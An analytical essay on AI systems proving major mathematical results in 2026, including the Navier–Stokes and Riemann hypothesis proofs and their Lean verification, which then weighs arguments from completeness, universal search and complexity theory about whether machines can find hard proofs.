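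The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The open question was whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can, even if the fluid starts at rest and the force acting on it is smooth. On 1 September, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and some easier ones. It asked some groups to prove that Navier–Stokes solutions stay smooth and others to prove that they break down.

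About 100 agents settled one of the easier problems, on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also passed the most useful ideas from each group to the others. When a further trained version of the model became available, OpenAI switched to it. Converting the finished proof to Lean took another 17 hours.

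OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at public prices for GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, had spent about a year on an approach from the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. They were using Claude, and in August they settled a version of the Euler problem. OpenAI launched its effort after hearing rumours that turned out to be about them. The rumours were themselves useful because they suggested that problems of this difficulty were now within reach. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had adopted the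 pair's method. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release, though it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to theirs.

### Four thousand problems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that they form 372 groups of related results and that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. So about 9 per cent of the problems led to a published solution or partial progress. The typical effort was three hours, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. That is short for a research problem,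 and a longer search might have solved some of the problems the model failed on. Mathematicians who advise OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI maths release*, 2026).

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians estimate the number of primes up to x with a standard integral. The Riemann hypothesis implies that this estimate is off by less than √x·ln(x)/(8π) when x is at least 2,657. There are about 2.2 × 10^18 primes below 10^20, and the estimate is off by less than one part in a hundred million.

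On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a proof he had found with Claude. It also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and govern the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. He published the proof only as Lean code, with a four-page note sketching the ideas.

In the note, Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of Stepanov's method, which proves an analogue of the hypothesis for equations over finite number systems. To limit the number of solutions, N, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution, as (x − 2)³ has a zero repeated three times at 2. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repetitions, so if each solution counts m times, N is at most d/m.

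Repeated zeros have no obvious counterpart among the whole numbers. Mathematicians normally detect them by differentiating, and nobody has a satisfactory way to differentiate a whole number. The new proof imitates the repetition with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn a highly symmetric function on one group into a similar function on another. Each lift stands in for a further repetition. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, so a sum over the primes up to a million needs a thousand lifts.

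Alpöge chose the direction. He recognised an argument in OpenAI's October release as Stepanov's method without the repetition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, identifies a result in that release as the start of Alpöge's timeline, which runs until 16 November. Alpöge had two ideas working together in a simplified setting and looked for the corresponding situation in the real problem. From then on, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him, using theory in which he had little expertise.

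Alpöge's account is the main evidence for who contributed what, and it has gaps. Claude compiled the timeline, and Alpöge expected some of the descriptions to need correction. He also suspected he had made many poor choices in the argument.

### Checking 17 million lines

According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the Lean code fills 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, probably more Lean than people have ever written. The theorem is short. In Mathlib's version, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2.

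Within a day the people who maintain Lean and its library announced that they had full confidence in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had examined Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement. Otherwise a library could redefine a term and prove something trivial under a famous name.
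- Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted the exported proof. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they can never accept a false one.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also ran his own checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms and that an independent checker found no errors in any of the 1,484,729 declarations behind them.

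Nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the argument from beginning to end. He had mentioned a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, but later said he had deliberately inflated the length as a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. The shorter proof passed the same kinds of checks.

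Rubinstein has used several AI models to write a 265-page guide for human readers. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it does not prove, so there is still a lot to explain. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something people can share, understand and learn from. That is a reasonable account of what mathematicians want from a proof, but it does not cast doubt on the theorem.

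### A draft written without AI

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, released another manuscript on the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Its author, Alessandro Masullo of Stanford, had used no AI. Vakil explained in *Hurried Announcement* (2026) that Brian Conrad had been checking the work for months and that Masullo had hoped to spend another year polishing it.

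Masullo had begun twelve years earlier, and the manuscript of about 940 pages covers a wider class of functions than Alpöge's proof. People using AI found errors in it within eight hours, according to a Chinese news report, 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026). Masullo and Conrad already knew of some gaps. Vakil said the problems would have to be resolved before mathematicians could accept the proof (IANS, 2026). The draft is a poor test of what people can do without AI because it was released before Masullo had finished it.

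### What made the difference

Complete provers and the language models of 2026 differ in the knowledge they draw on, how they use lemmas, how much computing power they get, and how people check their results. There is some evidence for each difference.

The zeta-function result is strong evidence that learned knowledge matters. Claude combined recent papers on the distribution of zeros with one that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. Knowledge also mattered when an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine reports that the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and that people substantially improved on the result within weeks. But access to known facts is not enough, since hammers can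 draw on hundreds of thousands of theorems and still fail to prove many that are already in the library. The models also seem able to pick out facts that might work together, and this is hard to separate from the ability to come up with a useful lemma.

The original code for the Riemann proof contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), which works out at about 21 lines for each. A modest search could probably prove most of the pieces once a proof has been divided this finely. Finding the division is harder, especially the few ideas that organise it, such as the chain of theta lifts. The higher-order provers failed on Boolos's inference until people gave them the right definition, whereas Claude itself proposed the length of the chain. But Claude did so after Alpöge had led it to the right setting,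 so the proof does not show that it would have found the organising idea alone.

Computing power helped in some cases. The same version of Claude found nothing useful in its first 650 ideas on the zeta function but succeeded when about 60 copies searched more deeply. Sumner's encouragement may also have contributed. But the October results typically took three hours of computing, and a saturation prover would have gained little from many times more. Computing power is also used in training, which gives the model its knowledge. OpenAI attributes part of its September success to a sudden improvement in a model it was still training.

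Formal checking seems to have mattered more for trusting proofs than for finding them. The 2025 Olympiad model had no proof assistant, and OpenAI converted its August and Navier–Stokes proofs to Lean only after its models had found them. Informal checking during the search, by other copies and by numerical experiments, probably helped more, though it is less reliable than formal checking. In *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), OpenAI judged at least five of its model's ten attempts at research problems likely to be correct, but it had at first believed another attempt that it later rejected. Lean was indispensable for the Riemann hypothesis because no person could have checked the original argument in a reasonable time. Formal proofs may also have improved the models during training, as they did for AlphaProof, but the companies' accounts of these results do not measure that effect.

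Claude's two attempts at the Riemann hypothesis show how hard it is to separate these causes. In August, Claude failed with little more than encouragement from a non-mathematician. By November, the number theorist Alpöge was choosing the direction, OpenAI's release had provided a new idea, and AI models had improved for three more months. To find out which of these Claude needed, someone could give the August model Alpöge's starting point, or give a later model the problem without his help.

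## Does solvable in principle mean that reasoning is solved?

Complete provers have a guarantee that the language models of 2026 lack, and some accounts of AI treat that guarantee, or something like it, as the main achievement. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Every provable statement has a finite proof that a machine can check.
2. A known procedure finds every such proof.
3. The reasoning that matters can be put as a search for something checkable.
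4. So reasoning is solved in principle, and only engineering remains.

Few people state the whole argument, but parts of it are common. Goguen (2006), in *Theorem Proving and Algebra*, recalls that some early researchers had "dreams of replacing mathematicians by programs". In 2024 Blaauwbroek and colleagues described automatic provers as "in theory capable of proving arbitrarily hard theorems", and therefore of solving any problem that reduces to mathematics and logic, but immediately added that combinatorial explosion usually prevents this in practice.

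Other versions of the claim concern neural networks. Malach (2023) wrote in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* that any intelligent agent a computer can simulate "can be learned, given the right dataset, by a simple next-token predictor". *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) says the transformer, the network design behind current language models, has a "universal capability to execute any computable function". In an online comment, candiddevmike quoted a still broader claim, that transformers "can solve any problem" if they may write as many intermediate tokens as they need, and objected that the same is true of humans, given enough years or generations to think.

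### Levin's universal search

A defender of the argument could point to a better way to find proofs than listing every string. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search that is, up to a constant factor, the fastest possible method for any problem whose answers a program can check quickly, which includes finding proofs.

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes the search, which runs all possible programs side by side and checks their output. A program l bits long gets a fraction 2^(−l) of the computing time. In one simple variant, the first program gets every second step, the second gets every second remaining step, and so on, so the order begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4.

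Suppose some program of l bits, perhaps one nobody has written yet, finds and checks a proof of a given theorem in t steps. Levin's search then finds a proof in at most about 2^l × t steps. The factor 2^l is the same for every theorem, so computer scientists call it a constant. If P equals NP, some program finds short proofs in polynomial time, and therefore Levin's search already does too.

But the constant is enormous. A program of 100 bits is about as long as a twelve-letter word. If it finds a proof in a microsecond, Levin's search may need 2^100 microseconds, or about 40 million billion years. A program containing the 3 billion parameters of AlphaProof's network, at 16 bits each, would be at least 48 billion bits long, and the constant would have more than 14 billion digits. A shorter program might contain only instructions for training such a network, but its running time would then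 include the training.

The search can be practical when a tiny program solves the problem, because finding and running a ten-bit program takes only about a thousand times as long as running it alone. Hutter mentions that researchers have successfully used versions of the search on some rather difficult machine learning problems.

### Hutter's algorithm

Levin's search needs a quick way to check answers. Hutter's own algorithm, called M, does without one and also replaces the huge factor by 5. It starts from a program that solves the problem correctly but perhaps slowly, and divides the computing time among three tasks:

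- With 10 per cent of the time, it lists all formal proofs in order of length. It looks for proofs that some other program always gives the same answer as the original and never exceeds a stated time limit.
- With another 10 per cent, it works out what those time limits are for the input at hand.
- With the remaining 80 per cent, it runs the program that currently has the lowest limit, first for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, and switches whenever a better program turns up.

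Let p be any program that provably gives the right answers, let t(x) be a provable limit on its running time for input x, and let u(x) be the time needed to compute that limit. Then M finishes within

5·t(x) + d·u(x) + c

steps, where d and c depend on p but not on x. Given an exhaustive search for proofs of at most n symbols, M would in the long run stay within a factor of about five of any faster program that provably gives the same answers and has a time limit that is easy to compute. Nobody needs to know the faster program in advance.

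The constants d and c can be enormous. Hutter estimates d at 40 × 2^k, where k is the combined length in bits of p and of the program that computes its time limit. He estimates c at 40 × 2^(m+1) times a term that grows with m², where m is the length of the proof that p is correct and fast enough. A proof of 1,000 bits would fit into two lines of text, yet it makes c more than 10^302. Before M can use p, it has to go through the shorter candidate proofs, so c reflects the same exhaustive listing that Turing's machine K performs. "In the long run" therefore means on inputs so large that 10^302 steps hardly matter, and no computer will ever finish processing such an input.

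Hutter acknowledges this in the paper, calling the estimates for the two constants "tremendous" and warning that the usual notation for running times, which omits constant factors, treats 10^42 as if it were 1. This warning is easily lost in summaries. For example, *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives M's running time as proportional to that of the fastest program, except for a factor of 5, and mentions d and c only as constants.

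Hutter suggests that better theorem provers could replace the exhaustive listing and make the constants smaller. He may be right, but then M needs good theorem provers to become useful, so its existence is no evidence that we have them. In Hutter's own example, matrix multiplication, M has since 2002 matched, up to its constants, every faster method that anyone could prove correct and fast. Computer scientists kept looking for such methods because M had not provided one.

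### What transformers can compute

There are newer theorems of this kind about transformers. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of operations in sequence before it outputs the next token. If it has to answer immediately, it can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, roughly those that need a fixed number of parallel stages however long the input is. It probably can't keep track of five objects through a long series of rearrangements. Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit, since the model can use its earlier output as input.

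Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine. If the machine runs for t steps, where t is at most polynomial in the input length, some transformer reproduces the run in t tokens. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To determine what the current cell contains, the transformer adds up the moves, finds the last time the machine was in that cell and looks up the symbol written then. Suppose the machine writes 1 in cell 0, moves right, writes 0 in cell 1 and moves left. The two moves cancel, so it is back in cell 0, where it last wrote 1.

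These transformers solve exactly the problems in P when they can write polynomially many steps. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), reports that transformers can simulate every Turing machine when the number of steps is unlimited.

These results assume that the model's arithmetic becomes more precise as the text gets longer. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single transformer that computes with a fixed number of digits cannot do arithmetic on inputs of every length. It must eventually fail on 1 + 1 + ... + 1 as terms are added, because rounding erases the differences between very long inputs. With an external memory and simple tools, it can again simulate any Turing machine. Many current systems have both, so this limit matters little in practice.

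But the ability to compute anything computable is common. An IBM 704 with unlimited tape had it in 1958, and so does a cheap laptop with unlimited storage. A transformer can imitate a program that lists every proof, but this saves no work, because the transformer writes at least one token for each step of the program. A search that takes 10^30 steps would need at least 10^30 tokens, while OpenAI's agents wrote about 10^11 to settle the Navier–Stokes problem. For proof search, the theorems about transformers therefore add nothing to the guarantee that logicians already had.

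### Whether training finds the right weights

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. People usually prove that a transformer can do a task by describing weights that would work, but such a proof doesn't show whether training can find them.

A problem can be solvable in principle, in the sense that a suitable transformer exists for every input length, even when no program can solve it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with T written steps can compute whatever a circuit of T logic gates computes, but the weights may be different for each input length. Suppose we number all the formulas of first-order logic, let a row of n strokes stand for the nth formula, and ask whether that formula is provable. For each n, the correct answer is either yes or no, so either a transformer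 that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gets it right. Suitable weights therefore exist for every length, but by Church and Turing's theorem no program can pick the right ones for every n.

Even when suitable weights are computable, training may not find them. It starts from more or less random weights and makes many small changes, each in a direction that improves the results on examples. If no small change improves the results, training has no direction to follow. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) raises this point about the debate over whether transformers are universal enough to lead to human-like general intelligence, objecting that such arguments "ignore whether learning can discover the target behavior". Recurrent networks, an older design, have been known to be universal since the 1990s, but the signal that guides their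 training can fade to nothing, which may prevent them from learning some of the functions they could compute.

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) proved in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* that this happens in a simple case. The model is given the links of two separate chains in scrambled order, such as A→B→C→D and P→Q→R→S, and a starting point, such as B. It has to name the end of the chain that contains the starting point, here D. It may write intermediate points, but training rewards only the final answer. For every chain length, there are weights with which the model follows the chain link by link.

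If enough of the training examples start near the end of a chain, the model learns this method and can then handle starting points further back than any it has seen. If the share of such easy examples shrinks towards zero as the chains get longer, even exponentially many training steps barely change the model's behaviour. An untrained model that wanders between two long chains reaches either end about equally often, so a reward for reaching the right one carries almost no information about which steps were good. The proof is for a simplified one-layer transformer, but in experiments easy examples also helped ordinary language models trained on mathematics.

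Another gap is that training uses examples of limited length, while a hard problem may need a longer chain of steps. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied an idealised model of training in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*. They found that a transformer with a fixed vocabulary can be expected to carry what it learned over to much longer chains only if the problem is in TC⁰, the class of problems it could solve without writing any steps. One obstacle is finding the last time the machine visited a cell, an operation that Merrill and Sabharwal's construction relies on.

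Kraus and colleagues also found a remedy. They give each cell its own label, so the vocabulary grows with the problem, and have the model record changes to a cell instead of its values. The model can then find a cell's current value by counting. For example, if a cell started at 0 and the record shows three changes from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0, the cell now contains 1. With this format, a model can in theory be trained to simulate any Turing machine, even on runs longer than those it was trained on.

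Malach proved that even a linear model, one of the simplest kinds, can learn any function that a program computes efficiently, if its training data include every intermediate step of the computation. He acknowledges that supplying those steps is often impractical. A program can write out the steps for multiplication, and a fairly small network without the transformer's attention mechanism learned to multiply four-digit numbers this way. But the steps for finding proofs would have to come from an efficient method of finding proofs, which we lack. Published proofs do not supply these steps either, because they usually leave out the search that led to them.

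*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that a two-layer transformer learns depth-first search under an idealised form of training. Depth-first search follows a path through a graph until it reaches a dead end, then backs up and tries another. The trained model also works on graphs it has not seen. But depth-first search is exhaustive, so the model still faces the combinatorial explosion when the graph is the space of all possible proofs.

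None of this suggests that training cannot produce good mathematicians. AlphaProof's Olympiad solutions are far better evidence of what trained transformers can do than any theorem about the weights they might have had.

### Questions that no checker can settle

The argument also assumes that the reasoning that matters is a search for something checkable. Proofs are checkable, but mathematicians also choose questions, make definitions and propose conjectures. A proof checker accepts any correctly proved theorem, whether it is deep or pointless. Definitions cannot be false, and mathematicians may need decades of further work to find out whether one is useful.

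In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat wrote AM (Automated Mathematician), a program that looked for new concepts and conjectures but proved nothing. It started with about a hundred elementary concepts, mostly from set theory, and a few hundred rules for varying them, finding examples and rating how interesting the results were. It arrived at whole numbers, multiplication and primes, and conjectured that every number is a product of primes in only one way. Later it found little of interest, because rules that had worked for sets worked poorly for numbers. The ratings came from Lenat's rules, and AM had no independent way to test them, so it was people who recognised its good discoveries, which they could do because they already knew them.

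Some of these choices can be tested indirectly. A new definition is useful if it lets a prover find a proof that it could not find before, as happened with Boolos's inference. A program could also score a lemma by how much it shortens other proofs. But both tests require theorems that someone already wants to prove.

The condition fails more often outside mathematics. Hutter remarks that the algorithm M is no help at all for "poorly specified problems", and most everyday reasoning deals with such problems. A doctor who wonders whether a patient's pain is serious has no list of axioms from which the answer follows. Even for precise problems, completeness may not be enough. Goguen thought that work on theorem proving had overemphasised completeness, because many applications in computing concern one particular structure, such as the ordinary whole numbers.

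In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes divided the problem of intelligence into an epistemological part and a heuristic part. The epistemological part is to represent the world so that the solution to a problem follows from the facts represented. The heuristic part is to find that solution from those facts. By the 1930s, set theory and first-order logic had solved the epistemological part for nearly all of mathematics. A complete prover will eventually find any solution that follows from the facts, but it is not a workable method for the heuristic part if the search takes longer than the age of the universe. For a doctor's diagnosis or the choice of a research topic, much of the epistemological part is still missing too.

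### Barriers that do not exist

The best defense of the in-principle results is that they rule out one kind of barrier and should not be read as estimates of time. Barriers of that kind can be real. Malach recalls the famous result that a linear predictor that has to answer in a single step cannot compute "exactly one of these two statements is true", however long it trains.

The limit on transformers that answer immediately is similar, and here theory agreed with experiment. Li and colleagues trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects and to do other tasks that seem to require many steps in sequence. The models needed only a few layers when they wrote out intermediate steps, but needed many layers or failed altogether when they didn't. This was useful because it showed that writing out steps would help a shallow model when more training of the same kind would not.

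Results showing that a design cannot do something are more informative than results showing that it can. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their limits on what transformers can compute also limit what transformers can learn, but that their positive results do not show that a transformer can learn to make good use of the intermediate steps it writes.

The formal systems behind the guarantee also turned out to be useful for training programs. Yang and colleagues compare formal mathematics to chess and Go, where every move follows fixed rules. No computer can carry out the exhaustive search that would in principle find perfect play in chess, but the fixed rules let a program play millions of games against itself and learn from the results. A proof checker let AlphaProof learn from its own attempts in the same way. Neither Gödel's theorem nor resolution was meant for this, and a checker would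 be just as useful for training if its logic were incomplete.

If a statement follows from the axioms, a machine can prove it given enough time and memory, without any insight that a mechanical procedure could not replace. Anyone who argues that machines will never prove a certain theorem therefore has to argue from time, memory or the axioms themselves. Solvability in principle does not establish how long a proof will take to find or whether any existing system will find it.

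Solvability in principle also doesn't show that the remaining work is only engineering. Unification, clause learning, premise selection, learned guidance and the invention of useful lemmas all belong to the part that the argument sets aside. The completeness guarantee for first-order logic has been the same since 1930, so it cannot explain why provers were not applied to the Riemann hypothesis for sixty years, or why a mathematician and a language model proved it in 2026.

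## Does worst-case hardness mean that finding proofs must stay hard?

Some people conclude from the hardness theorems that finding proofs will stay difficult for any machine. The philosophers Dean and Naibo defend this pessimistic conclusion and trace it to Lighthill's 1973 survey and a lecture Michael Rabin gave in 1974.

Rabin and Michael Fischer had just proved that even the arithmetic of addition is extremely hard to decide. Rabin suggested that the poor performance of theorem provers might therefore be inherent. He thought that, for a general-purpose prover, the shortest proof of a rather short sentence would "very often, perhaps even almost always" be impractically long. The theorem is weaker than that claim. It shows that any program that decides this arithmetic is extremely slow on at least one sentence of each length beyond some threshold. It does not show how common such sentences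 are or whether anyone would want to prove one.

### The premises

Dean and Naibo's version of the argument has four premises:

1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics.
2. The computational complexity of provability accurately measures how difficult this is. (Provability here is the problem of deciding, for an arbitrary statement, whether it follows from the axioms.)
3. For the theories that mathematicians use, this complexity is high.
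4. If a problem has high complexity, deciding arbitrary instances of it is inherently difficult for any computer that people can build and use.

They conclude that AI will not make open questions much easier to settle, but they expect computers to become more useful for calculating, checking proofs and suggesting conjectures.

The premise about high complexity is well established. Church and Turing's theorem implies that no program can decide, for every statement, whether set theory proves it. Weaker theories can be decidable but still very slow to decide. For example, deciding the theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication, which can express Euclidean geometry, takes exponential time in the worst case.

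Dean and Naibo also ask whether AI hardware could avoid these limits, since neural networks run on chips that do many operations at once. A machine that could add processors without limit would solve many hard problems quickly, but nobody can build one. Real chips have a fixed number of processors, so they speed up a computation by at most a fixed factor.

### Objections to the measure of difficulty

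The premise about how to measure difficulty is more controversial. One objection is that mathematicians want to know what is true, not what follows from a list of axioms. Dean and Naibo reply that truth is even harder to determine, because the set of true statements of arithmetic is far more complex than the set of provable ones. Anyone who raises this objection therefore has even more reason to accept their conclusion.

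Another objection is that mathematicians look for informal arguments, whereas the theorems are about formal proofs, which can take much extra work to write. Dean and Naibo reply that finding the idea is usually the hard part and that turning it into a formal proof is mostly routine. The Navier–Stokes proof fits this description, since OpenAI's agents took about five times as long to find it as to convert it to Lean.

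The objection Dean and Naibo take most seriously is that open questions are particular statements, which might be much easier or harder than arbitrary ones. Many hard problems have easy special cases. Satisfiability, for example, is NP-complete, but it is easy when every clause has at most two parts. The clause "p or q" means "if not p, then q" and "if not q, then p", so a program only has to follow chains of implications. The clauses contradict one another exactly when one chain leads from some letter to its negation and another leads back. If the statements that mathematicians care about were an easy special case of provability, the high complexity of the whole problem would hardly matter.

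### Statements that a finite search can confirm

Dean and Naibo respond to this objection by arguing that the machines' successes had all involved statements of a simple logical form.

Logicians classify statements about whole numbers by their quantifiers. A Σ₁ statement has the form "there is a number n with property φ", where a program can check whether any given n has φ. For example, "some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes" is a Σ₁ statement. If it is true, a program that tests 4, 6, 8 and so on will eventually reach such a number and stop.

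Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It is a Π₁ statement, of the form "every number n has property φ". A search can refute it by finding one counterexample, but no amount of successful testing can prove it. The twin prime conjecture, that for every n there are two primes greater than n that differ by 2, has one more quantifier, which makes it a Π₂ statement.

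Dean and Naibo examine three successes. The Pythagorean triples theorem is a Σ₁ statement because it claims that some n has no valid colouring, and a search can check the finitely many colourings of each n. The Robbins problem has the same form if one reads it as "there is a proof from these three equations".

Their third case concerns cap sets. A point here is a list whose entries are each 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if their entries in every position add up to a multiple of 3, and a cap set is a set of points that contains no line. In two dimensions, the largest cap sets have four points, such as 00, 01, 10 and 11. In eight dimensions, the largest known cap set had 496 points until Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind found one with 512.

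Their system, FunSearch, had a language model write short programs that ranked the points. A simple routine then added the points in that order, skipping any that completed a line. The programs that produced the largest cap sets went back into the model's prompt, and the cycle ran about 2.5 million times.

Dean and Naibo call all three methods brute force. Each one generated and tested far more candidates than a person could survey, without guidance from the mathematical content of the problem. They point out that most famous open questions about numbers are Π₁ or higher, so a search through the numbers cannot prove them. Mathematicians have usually settled such questions using methods such as analogies, ideas borrowed from unrelated fields and new abstract theories.

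The cap set work also shows a weakness in this classification, because a lemma can let a search confirm a statement that search alone could not. FunSearch improved a lower bound on how fast the largest cap sets grow with the number of dimensions, which is a claim about infinitely many cases. Yves Edel had already shown how to build cap sets in ever higher dimensions from one suitable finite object, so FunSearch only had to find a better object.

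### The argument after 2026

In 2024 Dean and Naibo knew of no high-profile open question whose solution could reasonably be credited to computing. Their examples of high-profile open questions included the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, and AI systems have since helped to settle both.

The Riemann hypothesis is outside the class of statements that a search can confirm. Turing observed that it is equivalent to a Π₂ statement about whole numbers, and Georg Kreisel later improved this to Π₁. Dean and Naibo point to a simple version by Jeffrey Lagarias. Let σ(n) be the sum of the divisors of n, and let H be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n. The hypothesis is true exactly when, for every n,

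σ(n) ≤ H + e^H × ln(H).

For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the right-hand side is about 28.3. A program could check this inequality for trillions of numbers without proving it for the rest.

The Jacobian conjecture, about when polynomial maps have polynomial inverses, is a different sort of exception. In *Brute intelligence*, benn reports that Alpöge used Anthropic's model Fable to find a counterexample. This result fits the pattern of low logical complexity, because a counterexample is a single object that a program can check. But the conjecture was famous, and it is on Stephen Smale's list of problems for the 21st century, one of the lists Dean and Naibo use to identify important questions. A question can therefore have a simple logical form and still be important and hard.

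The classification also depends on how one reads a theorem. "Every Robbins algebra is Boolean" is a claim about all algebras of a certain kind, and it counts as Σ₁ only when rewritten as the claim that it has a proof. The Riemann hypothesis is also Σ₁ when rewritten as the claim that it has a proof from the axioms of set theory.

If every Robbins algebra is Boolean, the completeness theorem guarantees that a proof exists, whereas a true statement about all whole numbers may have no proof. This difference does not affect how hard it is to find a proof that does exist.

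Dean and Naibo acknowledge that claims of provability are Σ₁. In a later blog post, *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, they write that "nothing in principle rules out" a machine settling a question on the level of the Millennium Prize problems by something like brute force. They add that people might come to regard their argument as obsolete if automation succeeded in enough of the cases that matter in practice.

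They also softened their wording. In the 2024 abstract, they describe the methods behind the three successes as "capable of deciding only statements of low logical complexity". In the abstract of the journal version, *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (2025), they suggest only that the results "obtained thus far" do not count against the inherent difficulty of finding proofs.

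### What counts as brute force

Blindly listing candidates could not have found the 2026 proofs, because even the shorter Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far too long for such a search to find. Dean and Naibo could still call the proofs brute force, but only if they meant something else by the term.

Their blog post defines brute search more broadly. A search is brute if it is general-purpose, so that its order depends on the system's internal settings and not on the mathematical objects in question. They count "the output of a large language model trained on general data" among these settings. By that standard, much of Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis might be brute search. The original proof also resembles the demonstrations they call unsurveyable.

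But this broader meaning makes the term much less informative. FunSearch tried about 2.5 million programs, whereas an exhaustive search for cap sets in eight dimensions would have considered more than 10^1975 sets of points. If brute force includes searches that skip nearly everything, calling a method brute force is no reason to think that important questions are beyond it. Dean and Naibo themselves ask why searching such a small part of the search space was enough, and whether the successes were luck.

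The Riemann proof also has features that Dean and Naibo associate with traditional mathematics. It adapts Stepanov's method by analogy and borrows theta lifts from another part of number theory. Alpöge supplied the analogy, so they could fairly object that the proof was not fully automated. That objection would be harder to make about Navier–Stokes, where people mainly assigned the agents and passed ideas between groups.

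People can survey at least some of the AI proofs. An AI system also proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker claim that the zeros stay at least some fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts have unpacked that proof.

### Worst cases and the problems people pose

Dean and Naibo's best reply is that their theorems concern arbitrary statements, so a proof of one statement does not refute them. This is correct, but for the same reason the theorems imply nothing about any one statement. For every provable statement, there is a fast program that proves it by printing the proof. Complexity theory measures the difficulty of infinite collections of questions, but mathematicians only try to answer a finite number.

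Hard questions will very likely always remain, as Dean and Naibo could also reply. Mathematicians keep posing new ones, and if machines settle the easier questions first, those left over will be harder on average. But Dean and Naibo concluded that AI would not substantially reduce the difficulty of settling open questions. If questions that people couldn't settle for generations start to take weeks, their difficulty has fallen substantially, even if harder ones remain.

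The theorems also apply to people, so they do not determine whether people or machines will be better at finding proofs. Dean and Naibo write that finding proofs is hard for computers for essentially the same reason that it is hard for humans. A computability theorist who commented on their blog post agreed about complexity, but saw no reason why machines could not become much faster at it than people.

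The weak premise is therefore that the complexity of provability in general accurately measures the difficulty of the problems people pose. That premise can be false even if all the theorems are correct. Go is a comparable case. In 1983 John Michael Robson proved that deciding who can force a win from a given position, on a board of any size and under Japanese rules, takes exponential time in the worst case. Programs nevertheless beat the strongest human players on the ordinary board, because they only need good moves in the positions that come up. A prover's task is stricter, because a single gap invalidates a proof, but it too only has to handle the problems people give it.

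Dean and Naibo suggest in their blog post that proof search differs from board games because a program that could decide provability could also decide every other problem in the same complexity class. But Robson proved that Go has the same property for problems solvable in exponential time.

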